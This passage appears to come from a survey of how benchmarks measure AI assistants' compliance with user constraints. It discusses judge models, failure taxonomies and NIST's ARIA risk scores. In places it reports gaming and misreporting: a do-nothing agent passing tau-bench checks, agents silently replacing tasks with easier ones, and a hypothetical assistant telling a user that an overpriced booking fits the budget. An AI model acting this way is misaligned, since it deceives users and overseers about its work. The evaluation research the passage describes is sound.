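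Canaverde and colleagues used the same threshold for sets of three constraints. They kept a set if at least 70% of tasks had a trial answer that met all three. For the remaining tasks, nobody had shown that this was possible. The models that wrote the trial answers were fairly weak, so a stronger one might have succeeded, but some failures in the three-constraint conversations may still have been unavoidable.

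Without such filters, models can often meet constraints by accident. When Sharma and colleagues had a model write articles from the main task alone, without seeing the constraints, the articles met about 50–60% of the general ones, which fitted two similar news articles (for example, opening with students at a protest). The articles met only 20–30% of the constraints drawn from a single news article, but those constraints often gave away so much detail that a model could satisfy them by copying. The researchers therefore rewrote only the general constraints that the model's first article had met by accident.

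The same check would be useful for travel and restaurant tests. If an assistant that is given only "plan three days in Rome" already meets half of the hidden constraints, its score on the full request partly measures what it would have done anyway.

### Rules the assistant was never told

The paper on Google's planning system *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) points out that two of *TravelPlanner*'s unstated rules may not match how people travel. One bans repeating a restaurant, and the other bans combining flights with self-driving.

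When they gave the system these two rules, its results on 180 requests improved considerably:

| Model running the system | Plans meeting every constraint, rules unstated | Plans meeting every constraint, rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.44% | 59.44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.33% | 33.33% |

With Gemini, 27 more plans succeeded, but the share that met every user-stated constraint fell slightly, from 74.4% to 71.1%. The gain therefore came from following the benchmark's own rules better. Choi and colleagues also cite a system that had all the benchmark's constraints in advance and used a solver to satisfy them. It reached 93.9% with GPT-4, a much older model.

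Breaking an unstated rule is a failure only if users would reasonably expect the assistant to follow it. Almost any traveller would object to a dinner reservation in the wrong city, but few would call a plan unusable because it repeated a restaurant they liked. The rule against combining driving and flying in one trip is more defensible, because someone who drives their own car to a city and flies home has left the car behind. But it would be a poor rule for someone who flies to a city and rents a car there.

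A benchmark can include unstated expectations, but a single overall score doesn't show which ones caused the failures. Designers could ask a group of travellers which plans they would reject before deciding which rules should count. They could also let the assistant correct itself. In a version with live web searches, Choi and colleagues told their system which constraints its plans had broken. After two rounds of feedback, the share of plans meeting every constraint rose from 26.1% to 83.9%. This version left out room types and house rules, which web searches rarely turn up, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

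### Answering without using every constraint

A question with many constraints can still be easy if one of them is enough to find the answer. Suppose a question asks for a museum in a port city that opened in the nineteenth century, has a glass roof and owns a particular painting. Searching for the painting may identify the museum immediately, so the assistant can answer correctly without checking the other constraints.

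Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, describe this formally. Let *X* be all the possible answers and *C* the constraints in the question. A smaller set of constraints *P* ⊆ *C* is enough to identify the answer *y* if

$$\{x \in X : c(x)=1 \text{ for every } c \in P\} = \{y\}$$

where *c*(*x*) = 1 means that *x* satisfies constraint *c*. The painting alone is such a set if only one museum owns it. Shortcuts can also arise when one web page confirms several constraints, when the question contains a name or number that leads straight to a useful page, or when the model already knows the answer.

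Deng and colleagues developed ways to remove these shortcuts from questions used to train search agents. They choose obscure subjects, combine facts from different sources and replace exact details with vaguer ones, such as "the second half of the nineteenth century" for 1863. When they dropped these methods one after another in a comparison using 3,000 questions, the agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, and the average number of searches in successful attempts fell from 92.3 to 30.7.

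Some of the lower accuracy with the controls may reflect unclear questions. In a manual check of 150 questions, the researchers found that 92% of those accepted without revision were unambiguous. Among questions that the agent had initially failed to solve, the share rose from 74% to 88% after revision.

When a test question has a single correct answer, an assistant that finds it without checking every constraint does the user no harm. But passing such a test doesn't show that the assistant will check every constraint when many places are plausible. For example, an assistant that ignores price will still meet the budget if all the restaurants near a user happen to cost about ¥60, but it could fail the same request in a more expensive area.

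### How reliable judge models are

In *ATLAS-Bench*, the judge model DeepSeek V4 Pro decides whether each recommended place is qualified, acceptable or unacceptable. In a sample of 201 places, its verdict matched that of human experts 93.03% of the time. Because some verdicts would match by chance, Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the judge and the experts use each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reported value of 0.891 means that agreement was 89% of the way from chance to perfect, and it implies that about 36% of verdicts would have matched by chance.

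Kappa can be low even when agreement is fairly high. Two people who compared the naturalness of constraints for Sharma and colleagues agreed 60% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.310. The gap can be even larger when violations are rare. Suppose a judge and an expert review 100 answers. They agree that 93 are fine and two are violations, but disagree on the other five. They agree 95% of the time, yet kappa is about 0.42.

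Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *COMPLIBENCH* that kappa can be misleading in such cases, and they report raw agreement for their own quality checks. But the low kappa in this example points to a real problem. At least one of the two found a violation in seven answers, but both found one in only two of those. Reporting separate error rates for violations and compliant answers is more informative.

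*CompliBench* tests whether a judge can detect planted violations in 318 simulated customer-service conversations. The constraints are company guidelines, not user constraints, but judging them requires similar skills. Yang and colleagues planted the violations by altering the agent's instructions without telling the judge. In one example, a passenger reports a damaged wheelchair and the agent processes the claim itself, which the judge wrongly accepted even though the guideline requires the agent to transfer the passenger.

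The table shows the range of results across the airline, healthcare and insurance conversations. For compliant turns, the judge also had to identify the relevant guideline.

| Judge model | Violations detected | Compliant turns judged correctly | Conversations judged entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |
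| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15–27% | 51–57% | 0–3% |

Ordinary violations are probably easier to detect than those in the test, because Yang and colleagues kept a planted violation only if another judge model had missed it. Some of the changes they kept may be harmless, since a judge that finds no violation may be right. A human expert who checked 100 of that judge's decisions disagreed with 16. The small Qwen model's success suggests that specialised training helps. However, its training examples came from the same process as the test, so it may have learned how that process creates violations.

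Yang and colleagues conclude that judges are too strict on compliant turns and too loose on violations. This is partly true by definition, because a judge can only misjudge a compliant answer by being too strict and a violation by being too lenient. How often each error occurs matters more, and it varies between tests. The four candidate judges for *SEQUOR* detected over 98% of violations but accepted only 85–91% of compliant answers. The violations there were deliberate and probably more obvious. Some of the supposedly compliant answers may also have broken a constraint, because models wrote them and Canaverde and colleagues inspected only a subset.

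The effect on a reported failure rate depends on how common violations are. If the true rate is *v*, the judge detects a share *d* of violations and wrongly rejects a share *f* of compliant answers, then

$$\text{reported violation rate} = vd + (1-v)f$$

For the judge used in *SEQUOR*, *d* is 0.988 and *f* is 0.115. If assistants broke a constraint in 50% of answers, the reported rate would be about 55%. If they broke it in 5%, the reported rate would be about 16%, more than three times the true rate. As assistants improve, false alarms can therefore make up most of the reported failures.

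### Code, judge models and people

No method of checking is best for every constraint:

| Method | Cost of another check | What it can check | Examples of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Very low | Formats, calculations and recorded facts | Rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format |
| Judge model | Moderate | Tone, reviews and meaning, as well as facts it can look up | GPT-5 missed 16–22% of planted violations in *CompliBench* |
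| People | High | Most constraints, including whether a plan suits a particular person | Three dietitians rated the same diet plans with a reliability of only 0.30 |

Checks written in code give the most consistent results, but they can measure the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes this problem in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The test's code checks whether the company's database is correct at the end and sometimes whether the reply contains certain text. If a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable flight, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Such an agent would score 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

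People can notice problems that the code doesn't check for, but they need time, relevant knowledge and clear instructions. NIST's violation rate changed after its annotators discussed difficult cases, which shows how much the labeling procedure can matter. Who should do the labeling depends on the constraint. An expert can judge whether a diet contains too much phenylalanine, but only the user can say whether a restaurant is quiet enough for them.

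Combining methods can reduce some of these errors. *ATLAS-Bench* measures factual accuracy by first using code to confirm that every cited piece of evidence exists and belongs to the recommended place. A judge model then looks for claims that the evidence doesn't support. Code suits the first check because it can match identifiers exactly, while the second requires understanding what a review means.

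### Audits of faulty test items

Even widely used benchmarks contain many faulty items. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for unclear tasks, technical conflicts and wrong reference answers, and found critical problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the faulty tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which cover programming and computer tasks. These figures can't be applied directly to travel or restaurant tests, and the auditing agent may have made mistakes.

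*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) divides faults into those in the reference answer, the scoring, the instructions and the technical environment. Tests of user constraints can have all four. The conflicting budget tolerances in *VeriTrip* may be a scoring fault. Contradictory constraints are a fault in the instructions unless the designers included them on purpose and expect the assistant to report them.

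*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examines 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, separating real failures from scoring errors and broken tasks. Because this audit covers only failures, it can find correct answers that a benchmark rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted, so correcting the errors it finds will always raise scores. Auditors also need to check a sample of successes, where they might find errors like the empty blocks of code that passed Vasileva's test.

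## How errors are classified

A violation rate measures how often an assistant fails but not why, so it gives developers little idea of what to fix. Researchers therefore sort failures into types, using several schemes that can label the same failure differently.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel room for Saturday for no more than 800 yuan. The assistant searches without entering a date, so the site returns tonight's price, 760 yuan. The assistant then books the room for Saturday at a non-refundable rate of 1,200 yuan. The confirmation shows this price, but the assistant tells the user that the room is within budget.

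The assistant looked up the wrong night, booked the room without checking Saturday's price, and misreported what the room cost. These are three mistakes, although the user sees only one broken constraint.

### By the mistake in the answer

Zhao and colleagues sorted failed answers to their planning problems into five types, leaving out refusals and blank answers. They labeled each answer only by its main error. The table shows each type's share of the failures.

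| Main error | What it covers | GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | Qwen3-32B | Range for 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or assignment | Errors in numbers, times, schedules, allocations or logic | 65.5% | 83.5% | 60.9–83.5% |
| Constraint omitted | A missing constraint or required detail | 15.1% | 4.2% | 4.2–19.9% |
| State tracking | Losing track of a plan as it changes | 11.3% | 6.3% | 5.3–11.3% |
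| Missing rationale | No explanation, comparison or check where the task required one | 4.6% | 5.1% | 4.6–10.7% |
| Format or structure | The wrong output format | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.7–3.4% |

Only one error type has "constraint" in its name, but the others can also lead to broken constraints. For example, an assistant can exceed a budget because it added up prices incorrectly or because it forgot the budget. The 4.2–19.9% range is therefore not the share of failures in which a model broke a constraint.

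Giving each answer a single label also hides some errors, especially for weak models. Qwen3-32B missed about 70% of the checklist items, so its answers probably often omitted a constraint and also contained a wrong calculation. The low share of its errors labeled as omitted constraints may only mean that the wrong calculation looked like the bigger mistake.

The hotel booking would probably count as a wrong calculation or assignment, because the assistant applied the 800-yuan limit to the wrong night's price. If it had ignored the limit, the error would count as an omitted constraint.

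### By the stage that failed

In *ATLAS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues attributed 1,826 failures to four stages of the agent's work: understanding the request (33.7%), using tools (26.2%), supporting claims with evidence (22.6%) and adapting the search strategy (17.5%). Among weaker models, tool use was the largest category, at 35.3%. In one failed run, the agent kept changing its search filters without resolving a mismatch between the kind of place the user wanted and the area, so its searches still didn't match the request.

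The hotel booking could fall under tool use, because the search had no date, or under evidence, because tonight's price is a poor guide to Saturday's. In such cases, Li and colleagues label a run by the earliest error from which the agent could not recover, and they give earlier errors priority over mistakes in writing the answer. They examined 176 runs, in which eight systems each attempted the same 22 search tasks, and classified the 156 failures.

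| Cause | What went wrong | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-scope drift | The agent searched the wrong records, place or period | 58 (37.2%) |
| Criterion mismatch | It found a relevant source but applied the wrong definition or rule | 43 (27.6%) |
| Intent rewriting | It replaced the task with an easier one | 16 (10.3%) |
| Final answer composition | It had mostly correct findings but assembled them wrongly | 16 (10.3%) |
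| Misread evidence | It misread a value or label on the right page | 12 (7.7%) |
| Retrieval dependency | It failed to connect findings from different steps | 11 (7.1%) |

Intent rewriting is a way of dropping a user's constraint without saying so. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find every paper in an online archive that met certain conditions. It gave a second agent the job and a list of well-known papers, then accepted the result without checking it. Two papers that belonged in the answer were never considered. Intent rewriting caused five of Claude's 18 failures, more than for any other system.

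The causes of failure depend heavily on the type of task. Scope drift caused 35 of the 64 failures on scholarly archives but none of the 15 on regulatory data, 13 of which were criterion mismatches. If the benchmark had included more regulatory tasks, criterion mismatch could easily have been the most common error.

Under this scheme, the hotel booking would probably count as scope drift, because the assistant looked up the price for the wrong night and then relied on it.

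In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) first separate system-level errors from task-level ones. System-level errors include malformed or unsuitable tool calls and web pages that block access. In task-level errors, the tools work but the agent searches or reasons badly. The researchers developed the task-level categories by reading sample runs, then had GPT-5 apply them.

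Agents often recover from system-level errors. MiroThinker-30B, a model built for search, made such errors in 72% of its steps on GAIA, a set of multi-step questions, but answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts online, it made them in 25% of its steps but answered only 17% of the questions correctly.

For search tasks, the task-level errors are ignoring evidence already found, relying on search snippets, stopping too early, following irrelevant leads and writing ineffective queries. On 100 tasks from XBench-DS, a Chinese search benchmark, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 and MiroThinker in one. Some runs with errors still reached the right answer, since GPT-5-mini answered 41% of the tasks correctly but the judge found only 19 of its runs free of task-level errors.

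The hotel assistant also stopped too early, because it booked before finding Saturday's price.

For longer research reports, Yu and colleagues use three other categories: neglecting contradictions or relying too much on one source, making unsupported claims, and "goal drifting", in which the report departs from the user's main constraints or instructions. They tested two systems on 100 tasks. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted from the goal in 51 reports and made unsupported claims in 25. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 but made unsupported claims in 80. Because the systems used different models, either the model or the surrounding software could have caused the difference.

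### By the requirement broken at each step

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, classify individual steps instead of whole runs. They use the word "constraint" for five general requirements on an agent, not for conditions set by the user. Annotators test a risky step against them in this order:

1. **Goal:** did the user authorise the action?
2. **Capability:** can the agent do it with the tools and permissions it has?
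3. **Factual:** does evidence support the agent's claims about the outside world?
4. **Procedural:** did the agent first make the necessary checks and get any confirmation it needed?
5. **State:** has the agent kept track of what it has done and whether it worked?

A step's label depends on the first requirement it breaks. The order of the requirements determines which label applies when several fit, and does not rank the labels by severity. The five categories have 12 subtypes, one of which covers actions that contradict the user's explicit instructions or constraints.

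In the hotel example, the booking breaks the goal requirement because the user authorised at most 800 yuan. The assistant also skipped a price check, which is a procedural error, but the annotator would stop at the first requirement. The final message gets a separate label, factual, because it contradicts the price in the confirmation.

*HINTBench* tests whether other models can find the mistakes in agents' runs. Its 430 risky runs contain 978 risky steps, but the researchers created 400 of those runs by inserting one to three mistakes into safe runs. The mix of errors therefore mainly reflects their choices and can't show how often agents make each kind of mistake.

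### By the effect on the outcome

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, sort violations by severity. Their tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a judge model check whether the agent followed them. For rules about the agent's output, there are three tiers:

- **Severe:** the violation affects whether the agent achieves the right result.
- **Moderate:** the agent breaks a procedure but still achieves the right result.
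- **Minor:** the agent makes a small procedural mistake that doesn't affect the result.

A violation of a rule about the order of steps is severe if the forbidden action succeeded, moderate if the agent corrected it, and minor if something stopped it before it took effect. If the hotel assistant had a rule to check the price before booking, its violation would be severe, or minor if the booking system had rejected the payment.

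Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 simulated customer-service conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score in 58 of them, but it broke at least one procedure in 48 of those 58 (83%). Many of these violations would hardly matter to a customer. Across all of Claude's conversations, 449 of 723 recorded violations were cases of writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. The rules also came mostly from the company, so the 83% is weak evidence of how often assistants break users' constraints.

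Some harmless violations still reveal a weakness. Claude sometimes skipped checking that a change had gone through, which causes harm only when the change has failed. Similarly, booking a hotel without checking the price causes harm only when the room is too expensive.

AgentPex can also count one mistake several times. If an agent invents a booking number, for example, it may break a rule about inputs, depart from the expected plan and fail to reach the expected result. Sharma and colleagues warn that this lowers the overall score and makes severity harder to interpret.

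### Finding the step that mattered

AgentRx, a related system that Barke also worked on, looks for the step where a failed run went wrong. Sharma and colleagues write that it derives constraints from policies and tool descriptions, checks each step against them, and identifies the first unrecoverable failure.

In the hotel example, the critical step would be the booking. After the faulty search, the assistant could still have looked up Saturday's price, but it could not undo a non-refundable payment. If the assistant had behaved the same way but the hotel had offered free cancellation, the critical step might instead have been the final message, because it gave the user no reason to cancel.

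### What each label suggests fixing

The table shows a likely label for the hotel booking under each scheme and a remedy that a developer might infer from it.

| Scheme | Likely label | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Wrong calculation or assignment | Have a program compare the final price with the limit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tool use or evidence | Accept a price only if its source shows the right date |
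| Li and colleagues | Retrieval-scope drift | Copy the user's dates into every search |
| Yu and colleagues | Premature stopping | Require Saturday's price before the search can end |
| Wang and colleagues | Goal, then factual | Ask the user before spending over 800 yuan, and check the final message against the confirmation |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe | Fix this before errors that don't affect the result |
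| AgentRx | The booking step | Add a check immediately before payment |

A check before payment would prevent more failures than copying the date into every search, because it would also catch a forgotten limit or a price that had just risen. But that check alone would leave the user without a room, so the assistant still has to search properly. The check also wouldn't work for a condition such as "quiet", which a program can't verify.

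### How consistently people apply the labels

If two people would label the same failure differently, the distribution of labels depends partly on who did the labelling. There is little evidence on how often labellers agree. Li and colleagues, for example, give no agreement figure for their audit.

For *HINTBench*, three annotators decided whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate runs. Pairs of annotators agreed 80.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. Wang and colleagues kept only the runs that all three accepted, so the benchmark probably contains clearer cases than an auditor would meet in practice.

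Those figures concern whether to include a run. A separate test with three other people is more informative about which label to give a step. After training on the same guidelines, they found 89% of the risky steps, allowing an error of up to three steps in position. They found the step and chose the reference category for 81% of all risky steps, and found the step and chose the more detailed reference subtype for 73%. When they found the right step, they therefore chose a different subtype almost one time in five.

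Models did much worse. When using the five categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 59% of all risky steps, and both found and correctly categorized 45%. Some of its mismatches may only be differences in convention, because the prompt didn't give the full order in which annotators test the requirements.

Zhang and colleagues compared their judge model's ratings of 100 runs with those of human experts. The ratings covered the same four stages as the failure analysis, and 81–88% of them matched exactly. But the experts rated the quality of each stage rather than deciding which stage caused a failure. Identifying the cause is probably harder, since a failed run can be weak at several stages.

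People reviewed 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged under its output rules and found no false alarms. With so few cases, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%.

### Shares of failures and failure rates

Most of the percentages above are shares of failures. They show how common one type of error is among the failures, not how often an assistant makes it. If a model gives *N* answers, of which *F* fail, and *Fₖ* of the failures are of type *k*, then

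$$\text{share of failures} = \frac{F_k}{F}, \qquad \text{failure rate} = \frac{F_k}{N} = \text{share of failures} \times \frac{F}{N}$$

Two models can rank in one order by an error's share of their failures and in the opposite order by its share of all their answers. In Zhao and colleagues' results, state tracking was the main error in 11.3% of GPT-5.4's failures, the highest share of any model, and in 6.3% of Qwen3-32B's. But GPT-5.4 failed on 37% of the problems and Qwen3-32B on nearly all of them, so state tracking was the main error in about 4% of GPT-5.4's answers and 6% of Qwen3-32B's, assuming that few of the failures were refusals or blanks.

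An error type's share of failures can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model has 100 failures, 80 from wrong calculations and 20 from omitted constraints. If an update halves the calculation errors, omitted constraints rise from 20% to 33% of failures, even though there are still 20 of them.

When one answer can have several error labels, the frequency of an error type can be given as a share of all labels, as well as of all answers or only the answers with errors. The 51 Open Deep Research reports that drifted from the goal make up 51% of all its reports, 91% of the 56 reports with any error, and 59% of the 86 error labels.

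Comparing shares across schemes is even less reliable, because similar names can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues attribute 33.7% of failures to "intent understanding", while Li and colleagues attribute 10.3% to "intent rewriting". The first category covers any problem interpreting a request, while the second covers only cases in which the agent substitutes an easier task. The benchmarks also use different models and tasks, so the gap doesn't show that agents understand database searches better than restaurant requests.

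The shares from *ATLAS-Bench* also can't be converted into failure rates. The 14 model configurations failed on about 3,500 satisfiable requests in total, so the 1,826 classified failures can't include all of them. Zhang and colleagues caution that their percentages are not failure rates.

Li and colleagues examined 176 runs, including successful ones, and found that scope drift was the main cause of failure in 58 (33%). The rate is probably lower in ordinary searches, because the researchers excluded tasks that a baseline model could reliably solve.

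## From failure rates to a risk assessment

To judge risk, a company or user needs to know more than how often an assistant breaks constraints. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the agency's guide to managing AI risks, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the seriousness of its consequences. A violation rate covers only part of the probability, because it measures how often the assistant breaks a constraint once someone has set it. It leaves out how often people set the constraint, how much harm a violation does, and whether the user notices in time.

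### Two constraints with the same failure rate

Suppose a recipe assistant breaks 3% of nut-allergy constraints and 3% of requests for a particular cuisine. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Out of a million requests, 20,000 mention a nut allergy and 200,000 name a cuisine, so the assistant gives 600 recipes with nuts to people who can't eat them and 6,000 recipes in the wrong cuisine.

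Anyone who asks for Thai food and gets lasagne will notice at once and lose perhaps a minute asking again. Nuts are easier to miss, especially under a name like "groundnut paste". Say that one user in five misses them, and that an allergic reaction is 1,000 times as bad as a lost minute. The expected harm is

$$\text{expected harm} = N\,e\,v\,\big[\,d\,h_{\text{noticed}} + (1-d)\,h_{\text{missed}}\,\big]$$

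where *N* is the number of requests, *e* the share that include the constraint, *v* the violation rate, *d* the share of violations that users notice in time, and the two *h* terms the harm done by a noticed and a missed violation.

| | Cuisine | Nut allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with the constraint | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Violations at 3% | 6,000 | 600 |
| Violations the user misses | 0 | 120 |
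| Expected harm, in lost minutes | 6,000 | 120,480 |

Cuisine violations are ten times as common as nut violations, but nut violations do about 20 times as much harm in total. The figure of 1,000 is a matter of opinion, but the ranking hardly depends on it, because nut violations do more harm as long as a reaction is worse than 46 lost minutes.

Whether users notice a violation matters almost as much as how often violations occur. If the assistant listed allergens clearly and only one user in ten missed them, the expected harm would fall by about half, the same as if the assistant made half as many mistakes.

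The total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Each recipe for someone with a nut allergy has a 0.6% chance of containing nuts that the person misses. If the mistakes are independent, someone with the allergy who uses the assistant for 200 recipes a year has a 70% chance of missing nuts at least once during the year.

Withholding recipes from anyone with an allergy would eliminate this harm, but also the benefit. NIST's definition includes both positive and negative consequences.

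According to NIST, field testers in the ARIA pilot said whether they would act on the answers, and red teamers said whether it was obvious when an application had broken a rule. But the pilot's overall score uses neither set of responses.

### Measurement trees

That score comes from a measurement tree, a structure that Greenberg and colleagues propose for combining different kinds of evidence. The bottom level holds the data, such as one annotator's answer about one conversation. Each node above summarises the nodes directly below it by a stated rule, such as taking their mean or maximum. The top node gives the overall score, but the measurement is the whole tree, so readers can trace the score back to the data.

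Formally, a measurement tree is a pair

$$\mathcal{M} = (H, \mathfrak{F})$$

where *H* is a set of nested groups of data and 𝔉 assigns a summary rule to each group. Any two groups either don't overlap or lie one inside the other.

Both the rules for combining answers and the grouping affect the result. Greenberg and colleagues use four answers, 1, 3, 2 and 2, as an illustration. Pairing the first two and the last two gives a top score of 2 if means are taken at every level, and 3 if maximums are taken. If the first answer forms a group by itself and the other three form a second group, the group means are 1 and 2.33, and the mean of those gives a top score of 1.67.

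The basic failure measures can also take this form. The per-constraint rate is a two-level tree whose top is the mean of all constraint scores. The all-constraints rate adds a middle level, where each request gets the minimum of its constraint scores (1 if all hold and 0 otherwise). Its top is the mean over requests.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same shape and rules can be partially ordered, provided each rule produces values that can be ranked. One tree ranks at or below another only if its value at every node ranks at or below the other's. If a new version of a recipe assistant breaks fewer allergy constraints but gives more out-of-date information, neither version ranks above the other, even if the new one has a better score at the top of its tree.

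They suggest this could make the scores harder to game than those on an ordinary leaderboard. But developers can still aim for a good top score, and readers may look at nothing else, so the protection works only if people use the rest of the tree.

### The Contextual Robustness Index

NIST used measurement trees to build the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, for the ARIA pilot. "Contextual robustness" means that a system keeps performing well in varied real-world circumstances. Greenberg and colleagues converted people's answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and used no judge models. The index has five levels:

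| Level | What each node represents | How it summarises the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A kind of risk | Maximum |
| 2 | Scripted tests, attacks or ordinary use | Mean |
| 3 | Annotators' labels or users' answers | Mean, or median for users' answers in ordinary use |
| 4 | One question, across many conversations | Mean, or median in some of the ordinary-use results |
| 5 | One person's answer about one conversation | None, as this is the data |

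NIST slides illustrate the lower levels with an invented case. Three users answer one question with 2, 4 and 3 out of 4, and a second question with 0, 0 and 1. The medians are 3 and 0, or 0.75 and 0 as fractions of the maximum, and the mean of these fractions is 0.375. Averaging this with the annotators' score of 0.533 gives 0.454 for ordinary use. The score for attacks is 0.838, which becomes the top node's score because it is the higher of the two.

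The slides also describe a plan to cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness. The pilot's index covers only one, whether the application is "valid and reliable".

### How the meal planner scored 6.30

The table shows the five items that annotators scored in all three kinds of testing of the meal planner.

| Annotators' item | Scripted tests | Attacks | Ordinary use |
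|---|---|---|---|
| Did not operate as claimed | 9.00 | 3.15 | 1.88 |
| Query not represented in the response | 7.00 | 3.05 | 2.92 |
| Guardrail violation | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 4.24 | 3.35 | 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 5.95 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| Mean of these five | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Scripted tests have no users to question, so their score is the mean of the five items, 6.30. The other two kinds of testing include further items and the testers' own answers, which bring their scores to 3.39 and 2.80. The top node takes the maximum of the three scores, 6.30, rather than their mean, 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues describe 6.30 as moderate risk.

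Taking the maximum makes sense because if a script shows that an application ignores allergies, good results from volunteers without allergies shouldn't cancel that out. But the overall score then depends on only one kind of testing. The meal planner's overall score comes entirely from a script that is mostly about hamburgers and hot dogs, and its score under attack could have been almost twice as high without changing the result.

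Taking the maximum also tends to overstate risk when the scores contain random error. Suppose all three kinds of testing have the same true score, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest measured score will then be about 0.85 points too high on average.

The table shows the published scores, which cover three of the pilot's seven applications. The last row is not part of the index.

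| | Travel | TV | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Attacks | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Top score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful because each represents a different application and task. The scores also have no margins of error, and the top ones come from different kinds of testing: attacks for travel, ordinary use for TV, and scripts for meals. The scores therefore don't show that the meal planner is more than twice as risky as the travel application.

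### How much a violation counts

The guardrail item has little influence on the overall score, which is an average and can therefore understate a serious problem. If annotators had found no violations in the scripted meal-planning tests, the top score would have fallen only from 6.30 to 5.24. An application that broke its guardrail in every scripted conversation but was otherwise perfect would score just 2 out of 10 on those tests, although in practice its other scores would probably suffer too.

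The index also gives every item in a group the same weight. NIST plans to explore weighting, but giving violations more weight wouldn't always raise the score. If the guardrail item made up half of the meal planner's scripted score, that score would fall to 5.94, because violations weren't the planner's worst problem.

The main difficulty is that severity varies within an item, so weighting whole items can't solve it. The guardrail item counts an allergen the same as too much spice. To separate them, NIST would need one item for strict constraints and another for flexible ones, or a severity label for each violation, like the tiers in AgentPex. Without either, the index mostly measures how common problems are, which is only half of NIST's definition of risk.

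The right weights depend on who uses the score. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that future versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own risk tolerance. A hospital could then give allergens much more weight than a recipe website might. But two organisations with different weights could no longer compare their overall scores.

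### A spoiler score that is not about spoilers

The TV application's score shows why the scores below the top node matter. Its 4.29 comes from ordinary use, where annotators' labels averaged 3.58 and users' answers scored 5.00. The users' score is the median of five items. Three (unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying) scored 5.00, inaccuracy scored 1.67, and spoilers scored 0, the lowest possible.

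The users' part of the score therefore reflects middling ratings for usefulness, not complaints about spoilers. Applications may have received those ratings because they avoided spoilers by saying very little, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

The result also depends on using the median. The mean of the five items is 3.33, and using it instead would lower the score for ordinary use to 3.46. Attacks would then have the top score, 3.55.

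Numbers on the common scale aren't always comparable either. The published values imply that Greenberg and colleagues converted "disagree" on a four-point scale to 3.33. A meal-planner user who disagreed that the application had suggested unsuitable food therefore added 3.33 points of risk on that item, more than the 2.50 points based on annotators' labels of actual violations in ordinary use. Greenberg and colleagues say future versions may need more consistent scaling.

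### Whether the items cover the concept

Before relying on such a score, researchers need to validate it by gathering evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. This includes checking that the items match the concept. For the pilot, NIST defines validity as how well an application's output met the requirements for its intended use. Most of the items fit that definition, but "unnatural dialogue" fits less clearly, because a stilted recipe can still be safe and useful.

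Reliability is less well covered. The standard that Greenberg and colleagues cite defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. None of the items with published scores compares an application's answers to the same request on different occasions. An assistant that leaves out nuts on Monday and includes them on Tuesday is unreliable, but annotators who see only one of those conversations can't detect this.

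These gaps may have arisen partly because NIST ran the tests before matching the questions to the concept it wanted to measure. When it did the matching, it could drop questions that didn't fit, but it couldn't collect answers to new ones. NIST intends to do the matching while designing the questions in future.

Some items also scored almost the same for all three applications. In ordinary use, "low-value information" scored 7.41 for travel and 7.42 for both TV and meals. Under attack, it scored 4.69 for all three. The chatbots may have padded their answers equally, or the item may be too crude to detect differences. Only two annotators labelled the category it belongs to, and they produced 65 labels in the whole pilot. Without this item, the annotators' score for the meal planner in ordinary use would fall from 3.56 to 2.92.

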